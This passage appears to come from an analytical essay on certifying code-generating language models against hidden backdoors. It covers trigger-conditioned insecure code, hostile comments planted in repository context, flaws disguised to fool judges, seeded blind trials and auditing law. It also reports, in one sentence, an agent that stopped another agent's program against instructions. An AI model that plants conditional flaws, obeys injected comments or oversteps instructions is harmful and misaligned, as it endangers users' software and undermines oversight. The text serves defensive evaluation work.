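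In this case the vulnerability appeared when a good example was missing. A bad example can also lead to a vulnerability, because models imitate insecure code in neighbouring files. A retrieval tool usually chooses the files by looking for passages similar to the task. In the GIF case it found the safe Targa code, but *A.S.E 2.0* notes that it could just as well have found a similar function without the check. A certifier who tests a model with one retrieval tool therefore has limited evidence about the same model with another. Text about security can also change a model's output even when it doesn't apply to the task, so a model tested with a system prompt that asks for secure code may do better in the test than in use.

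Comments in the surrounding files can have an even larger effect. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) placed insecure instructions in the code context of ten open-weight models while the programmer's own request was harmless. Between 77% and 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without the instructions. The models followed the instructions wherever they came from. The instructions are visible to anyone who reads the files, so they are not a hidden trigger, but a benchmark made only of clean files would have underestimated the flaw rate in a project with hostile comments by a factor of about 15 or more.

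Realistic repositories widen the range of conditions in a test, but they do not supply the conditions of a repository the testers have never seen, such as a customer's private code. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on generic benchmarks. This is sound advice for conditional vulnerabilities, but it replaces a single certificate for the model with a separate test for each customer.

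### Long agent sessions

Many code assistants now work as agents, which read files, run commands and correct their own mistakes over many steps. A trigger is more likely to appear in a long session than in a short one. If one file in a thousand contains it, an agent that reads 100 files has a 9.5% chance of encountering it. Long sessions can also produce conditions that no short task contains, such as the input length in *MetaBackdoor* or a problem that arises only after hours of work. In one of Fangcun's long tasks, according to The Straits Times, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

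Testers who could run 30,000 short tasks may be able to run only 300 long sessions. At 9.5% per session, about 28 of those sessions would contain the trigger, close to the 30 expected from short tasks that each involve one file. The main benefit of long sessions is therefore that they include new kinds of conditions. But they also give the model more chances to detect something artificial, because a simulated company needs a plausible history of changes, colleagues who answer messages and servers that respond like real ones.

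### Replayed traffic

Testers can use recorded inputs instead of inventing them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) took 1,126 coding requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, ran them through several models and scanned the resulting code. By the rule of three, a trigger that occurs in 0.27% of such requests had about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. Rarer triggers could easily be missing, and programmers working in a company's private repository may make different requests than people chatting with a public bot.

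Replaying recorded requests can prevent evaluation awareness from affecting the results, which no invented test can do. A language model has no information about its situation beyond the tokens it receives. If testers send exactly the tokens that the model would have received in use, including the same system prompt and files, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from use, and the probabilities of the model's answers are the same. A bank that wanted to replace its code assistant could record a month of its programmers' requests, run them through the new model on its own machines and compare the two models' flaw rates.

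Replaying recorded requests works only when the record is complete and the model gives a single answer. If an agent takes a different step from the recorded one, the recorded reply no longer fits, and the testers have to simulate the rest of the session. WildChat requests lack the files and system prompt that a company's assistant would receive. Most customers also won't hand their private code to an outside certifier, so the certifier would have to run the test on the customer's premises or rely on the customer's results.

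Even a perfect record of past traffic contains only conditions that have already occurred. Traffic from 2026 will not trigger a backdoor that responds to the year 2028. Testers can change the dates in the records, but they have to think of doing so, and a file dated 2028 that uses only 2026 software may look like a test.

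## Whether the generated code can be checked instead of the model

A company that installs a code assistant needs safe programs, so it may not need a certified model if someone checks every piece of code before it goes into use. Suppose the company's copyright notice makes the model write raw Jinja calls. Reviewers can see those calls in the code and reject them without knowing that the notice triggers them. They don't have to guess the trigger or imitate real use, because the code they check comes from real use, which makes the test trigger rate ε equal to the use trigger rate δ. A backdoor triggered by the year 2028 produces its first flawed code in 2028, when the reviewers can see it.

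Reviewers also don't have to tell planted flaws from ordinary mistakes, since they want to fix both. A 2026 Infosecurity Magazine guide for security managers recommends automatic scans and human review before anyone merges AI-generated code. It advises companies to treat such code like the work of an untrusted junior developer.

How much a check on the generated code protects users depends on *s*, the share of flaws it catches. If the trigger makes the model write the flaw with probability *p*₁, flawed code still gets through with probability *p*₁(1 − *s*). In the repository attack by Schuster and colleagues, *p*₁ was 73%, so if a check caught half of the flaws, flawed code would still get through about 37% of the time.

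### What static analysers catch and miss

Static analysis is the easiest check to run. Bandit searches a Python program's syntax tree for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones, and Semgrep compares code with a collection of written patterns. CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another, for instance from the function that reads a web address to the one that displays it on a page.

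*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two of these tools with human reviewers on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit on three benchmarks, counting only programs that worked. The table gives its results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

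| Programs | Who or what decided which were insecure | Analyser | Insecure programs flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure | All programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sample | Human reviewers | CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-4o sample | Human reviewers | Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 39% |
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 4.2% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| BaxBench | Working attacks | Semgrep and Bandit | 32.4% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
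| RiskyPy | A language model | Semgrep and Bandit | 93.8% | 47.6% | 45.5% |

The analysers did so badly on SecEvalPlus because many of its weaknesses have no typical pattern in the code. The high figure for RiskyPy is misleading because its makers chose tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag. The tools flagged about 90% of the working programs in that benchmark, whether or not they were secure.

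On BaxBench, programs flagged by an analyser were no more likely to be open to attack than other programs. The most frequent alert concerned the network address `0.0.0.0`, which attackers have targeted but which the BaxBench tasks require. An analyser can detect the address but can't tell whether the program needs it.

Combining analysers can add little. In the GPT-4o sample, CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep flagged 54%, but both flagged the same 30%. A reviewer who acted on a flag from either would therefore have caught 58%, only four percentage points more than with Semgrep alone. An analyser's overall pass rate can also look accurate when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the true share of 61%, but it missed nearly half of the vulnerable ones.

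Small details can determine whether an analyser finds a flaw. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rebuilds Python objects from a login token supplied by the user, which lets an attacker run any code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the flaw, but CodeQL missed it because it failed to track the data inside an error-handling block. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in a set of generated C and C++ code, while another analyser, Snyk Code, found ten in the same set.

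An analyser's clean result is even weaker evidence that code is secure if the model has revised the code until the alerts stopped. Lunghi and colleagues built a program that interrupts the model at each alert, removes the flagged code and adds the alert to the prompt. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 10% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were secure, as judged by a language model, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%.

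### Language models and experts as judges

Language models have become much better at recognising flaws. Yan and colleagues tested three of them on 300 vulnerable code samples covering 15 types of weakness. The researchers used GPT-4, as in the CodeBreaker attack, to disguise half of the samples from static analysers and the other half from both static analysers and GPT-4.

| Judge | Disguised against static analysers, no hint | Disguised against GPT-4, no hint | Disguised against static analysers, weakness named | Disguised against GPT-4, weakness named |
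|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 12.00% | 67.33% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 94.67% | 100.00% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 88.67% | 99.33% | 100.00% |

Without a hint, the judge could list up to three vulnerabilities in each sample. With a hint, it only had to classify a particular weakness as present or absent. The correct answer was always "present", so a judge that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't measure false alarms, which did occur when GPT-5 mini judged the output of clean models in the CodeScan experiments.

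The disguises were also aimed at older tools, so the newer models' scores may not hold for flaws disguised against them.

Even if the flaws aren't disguised, a judge's average score may not reflect how well it protects against a particular backdoor. If a judge missed 5.33% of flaws, each independently, it would have about a 33% chance (0.9467²⁰) of catching all of 20 planted flaws. It would almost certainly catch at least one, which could prompt the company to search for the rest. But a backdoor may produce nearly the same code each time, so a judge with an excellent average could repeat the same mistake and miss all 20.

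Expert judgment isn't a perfect standard either. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, whether each of 50 generated programs contained a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. The engineers agreed on 33 programs (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they would have agreed on about 47% by chance. GPT-5.1 agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

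The reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed much more closely than the two engineers did, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.36 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The question they were asked probably explains part of the difference, because it is easier to say whether a program contains one named weakness than whether it is secure. A buyer can therefore give reviewers a list of specific weaknesses to look for, but they may then overlook anything not on it.

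### Attack tests and formal proofs

Running an attack against the generated code avoids many disagreements about whether the code looks safe. For the Flask page, a tester can request `/hello?name=<b>Ana</b>` and check whether the angle brackets come back escaped. The test works no matter how the model has disguised the call, but someone has to write an attack for each kind of flaw and each way into the program. It also covers only the inputs tried, so the program itself could contain a flaw that appears only under a condition the tester never triggers.

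Formal verification can cover every input. A person writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A verifier such as Dafny turns the program and the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the program meets the specification. If the program has a loop, the solver often needs an invariant, a statement that remains true after each repetition. A model can write both the code and the invariants. The buyer doesn't have to trust the model, because the verifier rejects any proof that doesn't work.

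*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested how well models can write verified programs from formal specifications. On one set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Of the same tasks, 87.3% in Dafny and 46.8% in Verus were solved by at least one of the nine models tested. On a larger set of 4,006 tasks in Lean, a proof language, GPT-5 solved 38%.

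Models do better when the program already exists. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, reports that the best score on DafnyBench rose from about 68% to about 89%. Models taking that benchmark only have to restore missing hints in Dafny programs, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can build proofs for a large project. Newer models probably do better than these figures, most of which date from 2025. If the buyer accepts only verified programs, a failed proof delays the buyer but doesn't let flawed code through.

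A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Suppose a specification requires a function's output to contain no `<`. A function that always returns an empty string satisfies it, so the specification must also require ordinary letters to come through unchanged. Even then, the proof does not establish that the web page uses the function. If the model also writes the specification, a backdoored model could leave out the property that its flaw violates. Someone independent would have to write or check the specification and think of the relevant attacks.

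Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the verified code. A verified Flask page would need a specification of how Jinja handles text, and the proof would be unreliable if that specification wrongly assumed that Jinja always escapes text.

### How many flaws are ordinary

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security. They had 32 models complete 119 short functions, 100 times each, and ran functional tests and an attack test on all 380,800 programs. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

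How often generated code is vulnerable depends heavily on the tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, favouring difficult ones. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote functional code for 89.1% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 24.7%, so about 64% of its attempts worked but were vulnerable.

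*Broken by Default* (2026) reports an average vulnerability rate of 55.8% for seven mostly older models, rising to 87% for tasks involving integer arithmetic. Code in real projects seems to have fewer detectable flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. Since analysers miss flaws and raise false alarms, the true rate could be higher or lower.

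Instructions and surrounding code also affect how often a model writes secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of functional and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Insecure code in neighbouring files has the opposite effect, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) confirms for agents. If a model does worse in one company's files, the cause may be the company's existing code rather than its copyright notice. To test the notice's effect, a red team would have to change only the notice.

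### What the background does to a red team

Ordinary flaws can hide a conditional one from a red team, and an imperfect judge makes the problem worse.

When a model writes no flaws without the trigger and always writes one with it, a test exposes the model only if the test contains the trigger and the judge recognises the flaw. The judge's recognition rate *s* therefore lowers the effective test trigger rate from ε to *s*ε. For ε = 0.001, testers need 2,995 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw if the judge recognises every flaw. They need about 8,800 at CodeQL's recognition rate of 34%, and more than 71,000 at the 4.2% that Semgrep and Bandit reached on SecEvalPlus.

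Real models also write ordinary flaws, and real judges also flag secure code. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of secure programs, it flags a share *sp*₁ + *f*(1 − *p*₁) of all programs with the trigger and *sp*₀ + *f*(1 − *p*₀) without it. The difference that the testers see is

(*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that CodeQL flagged about 11% of the secure programs. The difference measured with CodeQL would then be 0.34 − 0.11 = 0.23 times the real difference. A rise from 19% to 27.2%, as CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, would appear as a rise of 1.9 percentage points. Testers would need about 5,800 responses per group, instead of 410, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

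Testers can reduce the background of ordinary flaws by looking for one weakness at a time. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that OpenAI's newest flagship wrote no cross-site scripting flaws in the working programs they tested. In such a model, even a few raw Jinja calls would stand out. The Qwen models wrote the flaw in nearly all their working programs for the same tasks. A trigger could hardly raise that rate, so an attacker would gain little from planting one. Log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries, was similarly common in almost every model.

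These backgrounds can change with each release. In the relevant tasks, code from OpenAI's earliest models in the study never read past the end of a block of memory, but code from its newest models sometimes did. A red team that compared a new model with its predecessor might mistake such a change for a planted flaw.

### What checking each output leaves out

Checking each output separately can miss a flaw spread over several changes. Suppose a model adds a function that fills in templates for plain-text emails, with escaping switched off because plain text doesn't need it. Weeks later, the model uses the same function for a web page. A reviewer who reads only the new change sees a call to an existing function and has no reason to object. To find the flaw, someone would have to re-examine the whole program after each change, which takes far more work.

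Design flaws are even harder to detect, because the code may do exactly what the programmer asked. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a payment function that accepts negative amounts. A reviewer can recognise the mistake only if they know the rule the function should enforce. Wu and colleagues found that agents produced functional and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold certain data. The specification did not say which data to withhold, so a reviewer with only the code and the specification would lack that information too. A general reminder to write secure code hardly helped the agents with these tasks.

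Some dangers lie outside the generated code. Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. The line that imports the package looks normal, so a reviewer has to check where the package comes from. Agents also run commands, and a command that deletes a database or sends a password to an outside server does damage before anyone reviews the finished program. A company that relies on checking the code therefore also has to restrict what the agent can do while it works.

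## What a certification would have to require

Checks on finished code miss some flaws, so a buyer may still want an independent certificate for the model that writes it. Certifiers of security products and aircraft software have long had to approve products they can't test exhaustively. Some of their methods work for code-generating models, but others require the certifier to be able to read the product.

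### Grading the attacker

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards. According to Persson's *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (2024), an evaluation establishes a level of confidence in a product's security. Buyers can compare results because all evaluators work from a common set of requirements.

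The value of a result depends on the attacker the evaluators assumed. They rate each possible attack from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High, based on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. According to a note from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, a product evaluated at level AVA_VAN.2 has to withstand attackers with Basic potential. The evaluators report any remaining weakness that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use, but they do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The certificate can therefore be accurate even if a skilled and well-equipped attacker could break the product.

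A scheme for code models could borrow this idea, but it would have to rank the people who might plant a backdoor. A stranger who uploads poisoned files to GitHub would rank lowest, a contractor who fine-tunes the model would rank higher, and a developer who controls all of the training and knows the certifier's methods would rank highest. A certificate could then cover backdoors planted by the stranger and state openly that it excludes those planted by the developer.

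### Certifying the process

Aviation authorities rely mainly on evidence about how a company developed its software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers write requirements, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them. The rules become stricter as the consequences of a failure become more serious. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development work because, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

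For the most critical software, developers also have to show that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. Suppose that a programmer had hidden this line in a web application:

```python
if company == "Acme":
    escape = False
```

The tests would have to include a case in which the company is Acme. The developers would also notice that no requirement calls for the line, and would have to remove it. This kind of testing is very expensive, and engineers dispute how much it helps with accidental errors, but it would catch a plainly written trigger.

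A code-generating model has no line of code that checks for a company's name and then produces the insecure call. The connection between the two is spread across weights that the model also uses for other work, so testers cannot list the conditions and cover them one by one. An inspector also cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. The practice of documenting each step of development still applies to models, in the form of provenance records, but a dishonest developer can leave a step out of them.

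### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical tests cannot show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. Engineers have limited flight-critical components to one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a component meets that limit takes three billion missions without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation.

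Butler and Finelli also reject two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix errors, which still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Certifiers of code models might make a similar assumption about scanners. Two scanners that each miss 5% of backdoors would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent. But if both use the same language model as judge, a flaw that the judge fails to recognise will get past both, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 5%.

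Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". Standards bodies have drawn different lessons from this. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although it notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

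The aviation figures don't apply directly to code models. Running three billion coding tasks would be expensive but possible, because computers can run them in parallel. Nobody expects code models to fail only once in a billion tasks, since even the newest ones make ordinary mistakes in more than a tenth of their programs. For conditional vulnerabilities, the harder problem is that three billion tasks drawn from the wrong set may never include the trigger.

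### What AI laws ask for

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers. Unlike the other two, it requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement from 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

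The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A web page open to cross-site scripting would rarely meet this definition. The auditor reviews documents and internal controls, and the act does not require any test of the model.

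Two passages come close to addressing hidden triggers. One requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff. Such modification is one way to introduce a backdoor. The other requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

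California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from offering audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must explain the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in evidence or access. A certifier of code models could meet the duty to explain its accuracy claims by publishing its results on seeded models, though the law doesn't require such trials.

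The other law, SB 813, creates a designation for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these auditors, and the law is not a state endorsement of any model. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit but cannot treat it as conclusive.

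None of the three acts mentions backdoors or behaviour that depends on a trigger. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, and its security rules for high-risk systems name data and model poisoning. The US standards agency NIST defines backdoor attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Neither document sets a detection rate that testers must reach, so a certification scheme would have to set its own.

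### Fixing the claim before the search

The certificate has to identify the exact model, since a few hundred training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. A certifier can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight files. Customers who run the model themselves can check their copy against the hash, but customers of an online service need an auditor with access to the provider's servers to check it for them. Many users also round a model's weights to save memory, which produces a slightly different model that needs its own hash and tests. The certificate should also list the system prompt, the sampling settings and the file-retrieval tool, because each can change how often the model writes insecure code.

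Next, the certifier has to name the triggers and weaknesses that the search covers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. For the Flask case, the claim might cover phrases of up to ten tokens in comments, planted through public data, that make the model write Python web applications with cross-site scripting vulnerabilities. The certifier should write this down before testing starts. Otherwise it could try many kinds of search and then define the claim around the ones that worked best on the seeded models.

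The certificate must also state what access the testers had, so that buyers know which methods were possible. More access is not automatically better, as the AuditBench results showed.

A certification should fix the amount of searching in advance, because testers can always get a clean result by stopping early, and CodeScan sometimes needed hours to find a backdoor. The certificate should state the number of queries, the computing time and the stopping rule, and testers should apply the same rule in the trials that measure their detection rate. If they spend six hours on each seeded model and one hour on the supplier's, the measured rate does not apply to the supplier's model.

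### Blind trials on seeded models

Without trials, a clean result could mean that the model has no backdoor or that the method doesn't work. To tell these apart, an independent group gives the testers clean models and models with planted backdoors in random order, without revealing how many have a backdoor. If the testers knew that every model had one, they could score 59 out of 59 by flagging them all.

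If testers detect backdoors at a rate of *D*, their chance of finding all the backdoors in *n* seeded models is *D*ⁿ. For *D* = 0.95, this chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485), so finding all 59 supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Allowing one miss raises the required number of models to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The certifier has to choose the number in advance, because a tester who may add models after every miss has more than one chance to pass. To support a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the testers would have to find all the backdoors in 299 models.

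Clean models are just as necessary, because a certifier also has to measure the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is about 7%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 100 clean models, but the CodeScan experiments had 27.

The seeded models should be as similar as possible to the supplier's model. Ideally, the builders take copies of that model and plant a different backdoor in each. They need the weights to do this, even if the testers later work through a text interface. If the supplier planted these test backdoors itself, it could make them easy to find. Copies of the supplier's model are less suitable as clean controls, because they would already contain any backdoor the supplier had hidden in the original. If the testers flagged many of these controls for the same piece of code, the certifier should suspect a backdoor in the supplier's model before suspecting a fault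 in the method.

Training 59 copies of a very large model would be expensive. A certifier could use smaller models from the same family but would have to say so, since the detection rate may differ. The certifier should also say how builders planted the backdoors, because they will usually do it with a short round of fine-tuning rather than through the pre-training data.

The seeds also have to include backdoors written by people who are trying to beat the test. They could work from the testers' published method and earn a payment for every working backdoor that the testers miss. The certifier should report the results for these seeds separately, because a good average can hide a poor result against skilled opponents. Each round needs new seeds, because testers will adapt their methods to seeds they have already seen.

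### Judges and testers

In a seeded trial, the detection rate already reflects the judge's mistakes, because a scanner that extracts the planted code but fails to recognise it as insecure has missed the backdoor. The rate measures these mistakes accurately only if the seeds include disguised flaws, since the judge will do better on plain ones. Any claim about how often the model writes flaws, and any later monitoring, still requires a separate measurement of the judge. That measurement should cover one weakness at a time and include secure code, so that it also counts false alarms.

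Illinois and California both prohibit making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and California's general rules also prohibit any interest that would impair the auditor's objectivity. California bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the audited company, had a major role in the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. A certification scheme for code models could adopt these rules, but it would need others.

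One is that suppliers must not be able to try again in secret. Suppose a dishonest supplier trains 20 models with different backdoors and submits each to a tester who catches 95% of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

if the results are independent. The supplier could then sell that model with a valid certificate. A central register of submissions, including failed and withdrawn ones, would let the certifier see the earlier attempts. The supplier must not be able to run the full test privately either, so the testers' prompts and the seeds have to stay secret until the round is over.

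### Expiry and monitoring

Certificates should expire whenever the weights or any other listed part of the system changes. The Illinois act lets each developer explain in its framework when it considers a model modified enough to need a new transparency report. That is workable for dangerous capabilities, which developers can expect to grow with large changes, but a small change is enough to introduce a backdoor. Even fine-tuning a certified model on a few thousand examples to make it more polite should therefore require a new certification.

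A certification needs to expire even if the model hasn't changed. Attackers and testers learn new methods, and a search that was thorough in 2026 may look superficial two years later. The certifier can then repeat the search on the same weights, preferably with different prompts.

The certifier also needs results from monitoring the model in use, kept separate for each customer. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model equally, and it normally writes a certain flaw in 1% of pages, but a backdoor raises this to 73% for one company. The average over all customers would rise only to about 1.07%. At the targeted company, the problem would be obvious after a few pages if the judge recognised the flaw.

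The scheme also needs a duty to report what monitoring finds. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but most categories of incident require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a certified code model should be much lower. A repeatable difference between files with and without some feature would be enough to suspend the certificate while the testers investigate.

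### A sample certificate

A certificate that met these requirements might contain the following entries. The model and the test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Weight files with the attached hashes, under the attached system prompt and settings |
| Triggers covered | Fixed phrases of up to ten tokens in code comments |
| Planter covered | Someone able to add files to the training data but not to control the training |
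| Weaknesses covered | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) in Python web applications |
| Access | Text output, with permission to write the beginning of the output |
| Search | Every token in the vocabulary, 20 undisclosed prompts, no early stop |
| Seeded trial | 59 of 59 backdoors found, 7 of 100 clean models flagged |
| Judge | Separate results for plain, disguised and secure code, attached |
| Result for this model | No backdoor found |
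| Earlier submissions | None |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change to the model or settings |

To work out what a clean result means, a buyer needs a prior π, the probability that the model had such a backdoor before the test. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − *D*) / [π(1 − *D*) + (1 − π)(1 − *F*)].

With a prior of 1%, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, this gives

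0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.93) ≈ 0.05%,

or about one in 1,800. Using 95% for *D* is cautious, because it is the lowest rate that the trial supports with 95% confidence. The uncertainty about false alarms hardly affects the answer. Seven flags among 100 clean models are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, and even that leaves the result between 0.05% and 0.06%.

The prior has a much larger effect, and the trial contains no information about it.

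| Probability of a covered backdoor before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.1% |

Buyers will disagree about the prior. A defence ministry considering a rival country's model may start at 10%, and a hobbyist at 0.1%. The certificate should therefore give the detection and false-alarm rates and let each buyer calculate the final probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain part of such assessments, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. They argue for treating confidence in the claim formally, which here means stating the prior as a number that others can dispute.

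Assuming that 1% of models have a backdoor, only about 12% of flagged models would have one, so people still have to investigate each flag.

The calculation covers only backdoors like the seeds. Suppose the buyer also sees a 1% chance of some other kind, such as one that a dishonest developer designed to evade scanners, and that the search flags models with this kind no more often than it flags clean models. A clean result lowers the probability of the covered kind to about 0.05%, as before, but leaves the other at 1%, so the total falls from 2% to about 1.06%. A buyer who took 0.05% as the chance of any backdoor would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

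### False confidence

Critics of certification can say that few buyers will do this arithmetic and that the rest will relax once they see that the model passed. Certificates have failed to prevent disasters before. In Panama in 2001, patients died of overdoses because of poorly engineered software in a radiation-therapy system that the US Food and Drug Administration had certified.

If a buyer reviews code less carefully because the model is certified, more insecure programs could reach users than the certificate would prevent. Suppose a company would be the target of any backdoor and has the model write 1,000 programs a year. At the 13% rate that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, 130 of these programs would be insecure through ordinary mistakes. If reviewers catch half, 65 reach users. A backdoor that raised the rate to 73% would add 600 insecure programs, and 300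 of them would get past the reviewers. If the model has a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor, that averages three a year.

If the company buys a certified model and stops reviewing the code, it can expect fewer than one planted flaw a year instead of three, but all 130 ordinary flaws will reach users instead of 65. The company would be better off only if a planted flaw did more than about 24 times as much damage as an ordinary one. That is conceivable, since the attacker already knows where to look, but the company could avoid the choice by keeping its reviewers.

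Supporters of certification can reply that buyers without certificates are not especially careful. They choose models by reputation, price and the supplier's own claims, none of which comes with a measured detection rate. A published trial at least gives competitors and researchers a figure to challenge, and a supplier that plants a backdoor risks its discovery if the model must undergo a hostile search.

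This reply works for a certificate like the sample but not for a logo on a website. The scheme could prohibit suppliers from advertising a model as "backdoor-free" or "certified secure" and require them to list the covered triggers and weaknesses wherever they mention the certificate. It could also make continued code review a condition of using the certificate in a contract. Insurers and large customers would probably read the details, because they have money at stake. The scheme could survey smaller companies before and after it starts issuing certificates to find out whether they keep their reviewers.
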